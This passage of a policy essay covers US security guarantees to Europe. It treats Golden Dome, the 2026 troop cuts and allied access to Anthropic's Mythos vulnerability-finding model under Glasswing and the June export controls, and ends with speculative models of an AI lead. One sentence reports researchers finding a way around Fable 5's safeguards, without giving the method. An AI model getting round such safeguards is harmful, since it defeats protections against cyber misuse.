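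American supporters of Golden Dome say that the allies would benefit too. Keith Payne, who has argued for three decades that missile defenses make American commitments more believable, thinks cooperation with allies could make the system practicable for both "the American homeland and allied lands". Payne (2025) dismisses the objections as a repetition of suspect arguments from the 1960s. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome creates a new missile defense bargain with US partners* suggests that cooperation on the shield could offset some of the political damage from stationing fewer American troops abroad. Poland's experience suggests that this would be a poor exchange for NATO, because the Poles wanted interceptors partly to get American troops.

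*Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article published by the US Air Force's university, says Golden Dome could help extended deterrence against rogue states but could threaten mutual vulnerability with Russia and China unless Washington shows restraint. An ally can welcome the protection against North Korea and still prefer that the United States remain exposed to Russia. A working shield of the kind Trump ordered would protect the United States against both.

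Canada would probably have to contribute radar sites and airspace to Golden Dome. Ottawa has confirmed talks with Washington about strengthening NORAD, the two countries' joint air defense command, and about related projects, including Golden Dome, according to Mint's *Trump's Golden Dome push*. Trump said in May 2025 that taking part would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became the 51st American state. Denmark fared worse, because Trump used the shield to explain why the United States needed Greenland, which greatly annoyed NATO allies, as Cavanna (2026) notes in *Trump’s Golden Dome is a destabilizing pipe dream*. Allies in 1983 had worried that a shield would make America indifferent to their territory, and had not expected a president to claim some of it for the shield.

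In Asia, people have worried about decoupling for the opposite reason, that America has become too vulnerable to keep its word. After North Korea tested a missile in 2017 that appeared able to reach the American mainland, South Korean and Japanese commentators asked whether a president would risk San Francisco for Seoul or Tokyo. A shield good enough to stop North Korea's missiles would answer this fear, even if it would be hopeless against Russia's.

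### The American retrenchment of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that about 5,000 troops would leave Germany. It also canceled the deployment of a battalion with Tomahawk cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles. Washington and Berlin had agreed on it in July 2024. *Striking reversal*, a policy alert from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that German officials saw the Tomahawks, with a range of more than 1,600 kilometers, as a stopgap until Europe had comparable missiles of its own. The United States had kept no ground-based missiles of this kind in Europe since the superpowers agreed to scrap theirs in 1987.

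In June the Pentagon also declined to sell Tomahawks to Germany. *At the NATO Summit, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling* (Fix and Terkhorn, 2026) collects press reports of further cuts to the forces Washington would make available to NATO in a crisis, including a third of the F-15 and F-16 fighters, half the strategic bombers and an aircraft carrier. On 18 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and called some allies "shameful" for refusing the use of bases for the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran.

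Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, described all this that month as decoupling by policy. In his Politico column, *Defense decoupling is no longer just a European fear*, he argues that the Soviet Union caused the decoupling fears of the 1970s, whereas the United States is causing today's. The contrast is a little too neat, because he leaves out Sentinel and SDI, two American programs that also raised such fears. But he is right that the fears of the 1980s concerned what Washington might do one day, and that in 2026 it was removing forces. Neither he nor Fix and Terkhorn mention Golden Dome, so people can argue that America is decoupling from Europe in 2026 without citing a missile shield.

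RUSI considers the loss of the missiles more damaging to extended deterrence than the loss of the troops, because even a fairly small American force can serve as a tripwire. This argument resembles NATO's 1979 case for new American missiles. The Tomahawks would have carried conventional warheads, so they would have been a weaker link to American nuclear forces than the missiles of the 1980s. But Moscow would still have had to plan for American strikes on Russian territory from the beginning of a war.

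Many Europeans had feared losing as many as 25,000 of roughly 80,000 American troops, but by mid-November allies expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly in Germany, with some reinforcement of the countries nearest Russia. *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times based on unnamed officials, gives two reasons: Washington was pleased with higher European defense spending, and the Pentagon had noticed how much it needed its European bases for the war with Iran. Congress had also barred cuts below 76,000 without consultations and a study of the risks. "The US is in Europe because it benefits the US," said the British defense secretary, Wes Streeting. The Pentagon was still working on the review on 30 November, according to Roderick-Fitch's *Pentagon Mum On European Troop Review Timeline As Spain Ousts Socialist PM*, and allies did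 not expect a decision until 2027.

### Why Germany did not get the missiles

Daalder infers that Washington refused to sell the Tomahawks because it feared Russia's reaction. If so, America's own vulnerability to Russian missiles kept it from arming its ally, much as Gerald Frost had expected a vulnerable president to hold back in a war. That would support the side of the SDI debate that most Europeans rejected.

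A shortage of missiles is a simpler explanation. The United States fired about 850 Tomahawks in four weeks of war with Iran, according to EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, and will need years to replace them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz accepted this explanation for the canceled deployment. Fair Observer's *Filling the European Capability Hole Left by American Decisions* quotes him as saying that the Americans did not have enough for themselves. But Germany had asked to buy ground-launched Tomahawks in July 2025 and was still waiting for an answer when the deployment fell through. The shortage cannot explain the first months of that delay, because the war was still months away.

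Trump may also have wanted to punish Merz, who had said that Iran's leaders were humiliating America. EUISS also suggests that Putin may have asked for the cancellation in a phone call a few days earlier, but concedes there is no evidence for this. The decision probably had several causes, and fear of Russia is the hardest of them to establish.

Broader accounts of the retrenchment mostly blame American priorities. The United States wants more forces for Asia, and Hegseth wants some for operations against drug cartels in the Americas. Miller, Edelman and Slocombe, in *Europes crumbling defenses*, think the administration is acting out of prejudice against Europe rather than any serious assessment of threats. In 2000 Slocombe thought America's exposure to missiles endangered its commitments, but he and his co-authors now see the danger in the administration's attitudes. In the model's terms,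 they think *a*, the value of the ally to the patron, has fallen.

### What exposure did not prevent

The best argument for shared vulnerability in the 1980s was that no president could wish away the missiles aimed at America. In 2026 the missiles were still there, but the United States reduced its forces in Europe anyway. Shared vulnerability was not enough to keep those forces in place or to keep the allies confident. Bergmann (2026) writes that the allies no longer see American guarantees as ironclad. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, finds that the German press repeatedly returns to the belief that Trump is hostile to the American commitment.

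The argument also overlooked that the United States could reduce its exposure to a European war without a shield, by withdrawing its forces. A war in Europe threatens American cities mainly if it spreads, and it is more likely to spread if American forces are fighting in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a war has a 30 percent chance of reaching the United States if large American forces are fighting in it and a 5 percent chance if they have gone home. Withdrawal then cuts the expected damage to the United States by five sixths, and it costs less than Golden Dome. A president can therefore reduce America's stake in Europe considerably even if Russia keeps all its missiles.

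Daalder describes how American withdrawal could lead to further withdrawal. As the United States pulls back, Europeans are building long-range missiles that Washington will not control. If Washington cannot decide when an ally fires at Russia, it has more reason to keep its distance from that ally's wars, because the United States now fears entrapment itself.

America's exposure to Russian attack may still have held it back somewhat. Nobody knows whether a president with a reliable shield against Russia would have withdrawn 5,000 troops or all 80,000. Daalder himself dates the first worries about decoupling to the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union could first hit the American homeland, so exposure may have both weakened and supported the guarantee. The events of 2026 are not enough to separate the two effects, because America's exposure to Russia hardly changed. They also involve only one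 administration, during a war that had put it at odds with several allies for other reasons.

No one has tested the nuclear guarantee itself either, since Russia has not attacked a NATO country, and American officials insist that the guarantee stands. ENSG's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026), a European study of nuclear options, finds fault with every alternative it examines and concludes that relying on the United States is still the most credible course in the short term. ECFR's *Disintegrated deterrence* is bleaker. It suggests that the "residual risk" that Trump would help Europe may be enough to make Russia's leaders cautious, which is the same hope that Healey's 5 percent rested on.

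## Who received AI cyber defenses in 2026

Since the Sentinel dispute, the allies had argued over the possibility that the United States would one day have protection they lacked. In April 2026, a smaller but real case arose in computer security. Anthropic, an American AI company, had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company did not release the model to the public, but let selected organizations, at first mostly American ones, use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

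Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme of that name on 7 April, says Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own trials. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, AISI saw a significant advance over earlier models but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

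### How a head start protects

Attackers who find an unknown flaw can use it until somebody fixes it. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill and a lot of time, so a tool that finds them quickly gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If defenders get it first, they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

Defenders also have to finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers get one nine months after the scheme begins, and that a bank needs eight months to search its systems, check the findings and make the repairs. A bank that joins on the first day finishes with a month to spare, but one that joins five months later is exposed for four months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards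 against misuse.

Outsiders get part of the benefit anyway, because much of the world runs the same software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a bank in Frankfurt receives the fix with its next update, whereas a missile shield over Chicago would have done nothing for Hamburg. But updates do not reach programs that the bank wrote for itself, or old machines that nobody maintains. A published fix can also leave organizations that install it late worse off, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw.

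Access alone did not solve the problem. By June, Anthropic thought that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had warned in April that giving Swiss banks broad access immediately could be a systemic risk because the findings might overwhelm the teams that had to deal with them. This risk is a good reason to admit banks gradually, but it does not justify admitting American banks first.

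### The first users and those left out

Anthropic chose the first users itself. It named eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the company promised up to $100 million in free use. It had discussed the model with American officials. But nine days after the announcement, some federal agencies were still trying to get access and the White House was negotiating terms with Anthropic, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes. This suggests that the government had not drawn up the list.

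Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the delay in wider access was also the company's own choice. Anthropic had planned a release for February but took four more months to build safeguards, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

Britain did better than the other European allies. AISI had tested Mythos by mid-April. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico contacted, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model. The Decoder attributes the difference largely to Britain's ability to test models. AISI had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and experience with at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office was struggling to hire. This may well explain who got to evaluate the model, but not why the launch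 partners included no European bank, since a bank wants access to repair its own systems.

In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the list, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. An anonymous official cited concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was already using the model.

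Euro-area finance ministers discussed their lack of access to Mythos in Brussels on 4 May. Germany's central bank had urged the EU to demand it, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test themselves realistically against an attacker who had it. The European Central Bank was asking banks how they were preparing. The ministers left without an agreement, but supervisors made clear that they expected equal treatment. The Next Web blames Washington for the refusal, but the American objection it describes was to the expansion as a whole, and Anthropic had promised European officials access "soon" without signing anything.

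The company did not help its case in Brussels by declining to meet members of the European Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It reportedly considered the invitation too short notice, according to *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the parliament, was concerned that a private company controlled models with such far-reaching effects.

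OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, offered the European Commission access to a new model that spring, saying it wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. The Commission, the EU's executive, meanwhile put pressure on Anthropic. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had enforcement powers in August, it would ensure access to Mythos if needed. Laura Caroli, who had helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the EU's position was weakened because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market, which would have given the company binding obligations.

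Commission officials then flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The White House had apparently dropped its objection to a larger group. ENISA still had no access. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," its spokesperson said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

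### The export controls of June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests.

Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use either one, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both versions for everyone, including Americans. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

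Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. He acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The administration complained that the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

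Even if Lutnick was right about the danger, his reason fits a control on China and Russia better than one on Britain and Germany. The legal basis was also questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

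The order did not affect the older Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use it. ENISA had no such fallback. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes the EU as losing access days after Anthropic offered it, but ENISA was still negotiating access when the order came and had never begun to use the model. An agency official confirmed in early June that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 1 July the Commission said that the invitation had still not led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude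 Mythos access* (2026).

For two weeks the order requiring a license for Mythos 5 had left both American and allied organizations without it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. All the organizations on the list were American, according to Chatham House, so the government restored access to selected American organizations first.

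That same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exports of the models no longer required a license. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations and was still coordinating with the government on the other partners, at home and abroad. Restoring their access was formally Anthropic's decision again, but the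 company evidently did not want to make it without Washington's agreement.

### The allied response

Within a week of the June order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, reports that leading figures called the order a self-inflicted setback that weakened collective defense. It adds that American and European security specialists still trusted each other after years of joint work. They objected that a government could cut off access overnight.

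At a G7 summit in France around the same time, leaders had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Talks there also covered a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House expected such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest. It also warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash.

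The EU formally responded on 7 July with a plan announced in the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan aimed to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to set up regular channels for secure access to them. The French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral had started work on a European alternative to Mythos before the American order. The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe cannot achieve full technological independence and expects it to focus first on national security data. It also notes reports that Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did, although not what Mythos 5 did. If those reports are right, the June order stopped allied defenders from using an American model when a Chinese substitute was available to them and everyone else.

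### Access from September to November

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing it and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The AI Office's enforcement powers, which began in August, may have helped, but the Commission did not say so.

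Techzine reports that ENISA could use the model only for defense and did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that AISI did not get it either, so even Britain had lost its early access for the time being. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company or the government had held back the new version. ENISA's access also did little directly for European banks and utilities, which wanted to search their own systems.

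By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The agency therefore no longer depended on a single company, though both companies were American. The Next Web reported that by June OpenAI had also started Daybreak, its own program for finding and patching software flaws.

On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger program that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. It includes Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members move into one of the levels. In November the company released Mythos 5.2, again only to organizations it had vetted. AISI returned as a tester before that release, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

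Allies were still asking for something firmer. The June order had barred Australian security agencies along with everyone else, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from these partners and that Australia should get priority access to the best American AI tools. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* also quotes David Wroe of Good Ancestors, who welcomed her remarks. He wanted Australia to get access first, but understood why American companies and officials were careful about whom they gave it to.

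## What the SDI debate suggests about an AI lead

An AI lead is a period in which the United States has much more capable AI systems than its rivals and allies. If this lead extended beyond computer security, it might protect Americans from missiles as well as hackers. Europeans would then be exposed to a danger that their protector had escaped, as they feared would happen with SDI. Analysts have mostly studied how such a lead would affect America's rivals and have written much less about the American security guarantee, so most of the inferences about the guarantee that follow are this reference's own.

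### Cheaper interceptors

Nitze's test for SDI was whether stopping one more warhead would cost less than adding one. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead might pass this test by the mid-2030s. Much of the price of a rocket goes to engineers, lawyers and accountants, and AI could do most of their work. Pimpale thinks military hardware could become about ten times cheaper for the leader, while its rivals keep paying the old price. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender could outbuild the attacker.

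That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would only bring interceptors down to the price of missiles, and the accounts Pimpale cites, from two American rocket companies, suggest that even this would be difficult. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 or 22 percent, and production and launches the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have to cut production and launch costs by two thirds to four fifths to reach a tenfold fall. Pimpale replies that components could also become much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

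His shield would put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. By the rough estimate given earlier for Golden Dome, it takes about 290 interceptors to keep one within reach of a launch site. Even at $100,000 each, countering one more $1 million missile in the same salvo would cost $29 million. Interceptors that strike later in the flight avoid this problem but have to cope with decoys.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more skeptical than Pimpale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, they agreed that AI could help to predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But AI learns to recognize decoys from examples, and Russia and China can hide theirs or stage misleading tests. Both countries would also have years to respond while the United States built its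 system. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb smuggled into the country.

### Finding the missiles before launch

A president could also protect American cities by destroying an enemy's missiles on the ground and at sea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and might pinpoint the vehicles that carry mobile missiles. They think the sole owner of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) might escape nuclear retaliation altogether.

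Submarines are hard to find because radar barely works under water and the sea is noisy. A sensor may pick up a faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, or a wake on the surface. AI could combine thousands of such readings into a usable track. Pimpale would add satellites that search with lasers to a depth of about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines they find.

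In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the technology would have advanced as much as it would in a century at the old rate, and the last of twelve new American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and say that measurements of AI's effect on science are still scarce.

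Winter-Levy doubts that any state could be sure of finding every submarine at once in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Nobody could rehearse such an operation. The defender could jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and netting over roads can hide missile launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports a stronger view from Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks AI may improve military deception more than detection and so help nuclear deterrence survive.

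A strike that missed a few weapons could still limit the damage, especially if missile defenses stopped some of the surviving warheads. Suppose Russia has 1,550 warheads, an American strike destroys 95 percent of them, and interceptors stop 80 percent of the rest. About 16 get through. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If a single full submarine escapes and the strike destroys everything else, 40 warheads get through at the same interception rate.

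Nuclear strategists disagree about whether such a result would matter. Many academics think that even a few surviving weapons would deter any sane president. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it expects the United States to limit its losses. Gerald Frost made the same argument for SDI.

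For an ally, a disarming strike is worse than a shield, because it protects America only if the president orders it before the enemy launches. In any crisis, Russia would have a reason to fire early, before it lost its missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states losing ground might let machines make the launch decision. American planners might leave Russia's shorter-range missiles for later because those missiles cannot reach the United States, but they can hit Europe. Entrapment, or being drawn into an American war, is therefore a more obvious danger for Europeans than decoupling.

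The allies might also not know that an AI lead had made the United States safer. They would see interceptors going into orbit, but Winter-Levy points out that outsiders would notice little if AI only analyzed data the United States already collects. The US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, and this seems to have played little part in the European debate over SDI. Secrecy would also limit any benefit to the American guarantee, because an advantage could not deter Moscow if Moscow did not know about it.

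### Defending and attacking computer networks

Of these forms of protection, only AI cyber defense already exists to any extent, and it has obvious gaps. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe power grids and water systems that go unrepaired for years, sometimes because they cannot stop running and sometimes because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore think attackers have the advantage against such systems, while Winter-Levy considers the question open.

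Better network defenses could stop an enemy from threatening blackouts in American cities to keep the United States out of a war, though they would not stop a missile. Holst similarly thought a light missile defense could rule out blackmail with one or two warheads.

Better cyber defenses could reduce America's stake in Europe. In 2017 malicious software aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck. If American companies had much better defenses than European ones, the United States would have less reason to worry about a cyberwar in Europe.

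AI could also help the United States attack the networks through which an enemy orders a nuclear launch. Winter-Levy calls this the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command systems, but he expects it to delay retaliation rather than prevent it. An attacker could not test malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Some states have also prepared to retaliate in case their leaders cannot give orders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

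### How a lead would change the patron's decision

In the earlier model, a shield that reduces all nuclear dangers equally decouples a patron from its ally only if the patron would refuse to fight an ordinary war for that ally. SDI would have changed only how much of the nuclear danger the patron escaped, but an AI lead could also change the ally's value, *a*, and the ordinary costs of war, *K*.

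| | How a lead could raise it | How a lead could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, the ally's value | The patron needs allied chips, machines and support against China | The patron makes more at home and needs fewer bases and trading partners |
| *b* and *c*, the danger at home from staying out and from fighting | Frightened rivals put their weapons on a hair trigger | Interceptors, disarming strikes and cyber defenses protect the patron |
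| *K*, the ordinary costs of war | The patron has to fight an enemy that also uses AI | Machines replace soldiers |

The possible fall in *a* is the largest difference from SDI, because a missile shield would not have made West German industry less valuable. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers an extreme case in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output, but a much smaller change could matter. Pruet and colleagues note that technology that frees a state from foreign supplies can slowly unsettle its alliances. They cite Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process, which reduced its need for imported saltpeter to make explosives.

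An AI lead could weaken the American guarantee to Europe. In one scenario, by the late 2030s AI runs most American factories, the country makes all its own chips, and interceptors and sensors have removed 80 percent of the danger from Russian missiles. Russia then attacks Estonia. Before the lead, America had *a* = 30, *b* = 40, *c* = 40 and *K* = 20, so it would have fought, because *a* + *b* (70) exceeded *c* + *K* (60). The missile protection alone would not have changed that, since it cuts *b* and *c* to 8 each, making the sums 38 and 28. But self-sufficiency has also halved *a*, the value of European allies, to 15. The sums are now 23 and 28, so America stays out.

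In the opposite scenario, the United States still depends on Dutch machines for making advanced chips and on European support against China. Its AI has removed only half of the nuclear danger, but drones do most of the fighting. The patron is Frost's America (*a* = 30, *b* = 10, *c* = 50), which stayed out of the war when it had no shield. The drones cut *K* from 20 to 5, so the sums are 35 for fighting and 30 against, and the patron fights. If *K* had stayed at 20, the sum against would have been 45, and the patron would have stayed out.

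These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that SDI is an incomplete guide to the effects of an AI lead. An AI lead could decouple a patron from its allies where SDI would not have, and it could also lead a patron to fight with much less protection than SDI's supporters thought necessary. Some of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about "riskless warfare", in which AI makes it politically easier to go to war. If the drones were fighting over Estonia, mainly Americans would be spared the risk.

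The value of allies may also depend on how far the contest with China has gone. Forethought thinks the United States needs allied help to win it, but worries that Washington could do without its allies once it had superintelligence. On this view, the American security guarantee might be strong during the race and weaken after an American victory. A president who no longer feared Moscow might also see little reason to keep Russia out of Eastern Europe.

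All of this assumes that the lead makes the United States safer. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether advanced AI will change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. In the second case Americans might share more dangers with Europeans, but those dangers would not add to *b*, because defending Estonia would not stop a terrorist with an engineered virus. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the AI race. As long as Russia can retaliate against American cities, the United States shares most of Europe's danger, whoever has the better AI.

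### Why exclusion is more often a choice

Even if Washington had wanted to protect Europe and America equally, SDI would have protected Europe less well, because missiles aimed at Europe would have flown lower and arrived sooner. An AI program that finds software flaws works as well in Frankfurt as in Chicago. Copying it costs almost nothing, although running it takes computing power, which was scarce in 2026. When an ally lacks such a program, it is usually because someone decided to withhold it. Europeans may therefore learn more about how far Washington values or trusts them from a refusal than they would have from gaps in a missile shield.

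The contrast applies less to missile defense. AI may design a better interceptor, but somebody still has to build it and station it within reach of the missile, so an ally could receive the plans and remain undefended for years.

A government's reason for wanting AI also affects whether it will share the technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a state can keep its systems largely to itself if they are mainly useful militarily. If their value is mainly economic, the state benefits only by spreading them through its economy, and ideally to its allies. Mythos was useful for both defending and attacking banks, which helps explain why Washington's policy on it changed so often in 2026.

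Private companies own the AI systems, whereas the SDI contractors worked for the Pentagon and could not have sold a missile shield to West Germany. Pruet and colleagues estimate that private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Forethought sees this as an opportunity for the allies, since AI companies want more customers and higher prices. But the June 2026 export order showed that the US government could stop a company from selling. An ally now has to persuade both the company and the government, and a company willing to sell today may later change its prices, safety rules or owners.

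### How long a lead lasts

SDI's critics could assume that a shield, once built, would protect the United States for years. An AI lead may be much shorter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded that, on cyber tasks, two leading models that anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, which their developers control. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in most of 2025.

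The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The second model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time.

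These results are weak evidence about a lead in other fields, as AISI cautions. The simulated network had no active defenders. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were also older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. AISI does not claim that open models will catch up with those two as quickly. In a later test, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder.

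If the gap of four to seven months did hold, it would be too short for many defenders. The bank in the earlier example needed eight months to repair its systems. Even with access from the first day, it would be exposed for one to four months after attackers could download an equally good model.

Estimates of the lead for AI in general vary widely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Anthropic says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling and distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic would profit from both measures. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief dismisses a lead of a few months as militarily meaningless because armed forces take much longer to adopt new technology.

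That objection is convincing for missile defense, which would require thousands of satellites. It is weaker for software, where a few months may be enough to repair a network or analyze old satellite images. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that when hardware takes years to build, an opponent's AI might also find its weaknesses faster than anyone could correct them. The first of America's new missile submarines, for example, will have taken eleven years to build if it is finished on schedule in 2031.

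A lead could also last longer if AI speeds up AI research, since the leader would then improve faster than its followers. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether one state turns AI into a military advantage faster than others can adapt, and an ally would have to watch for the same thing. A lead of a few months probably cannot decouple the United States from Europe through missile defense, but it can leave European networks exposed while American ones are safe.

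### The case against sharing

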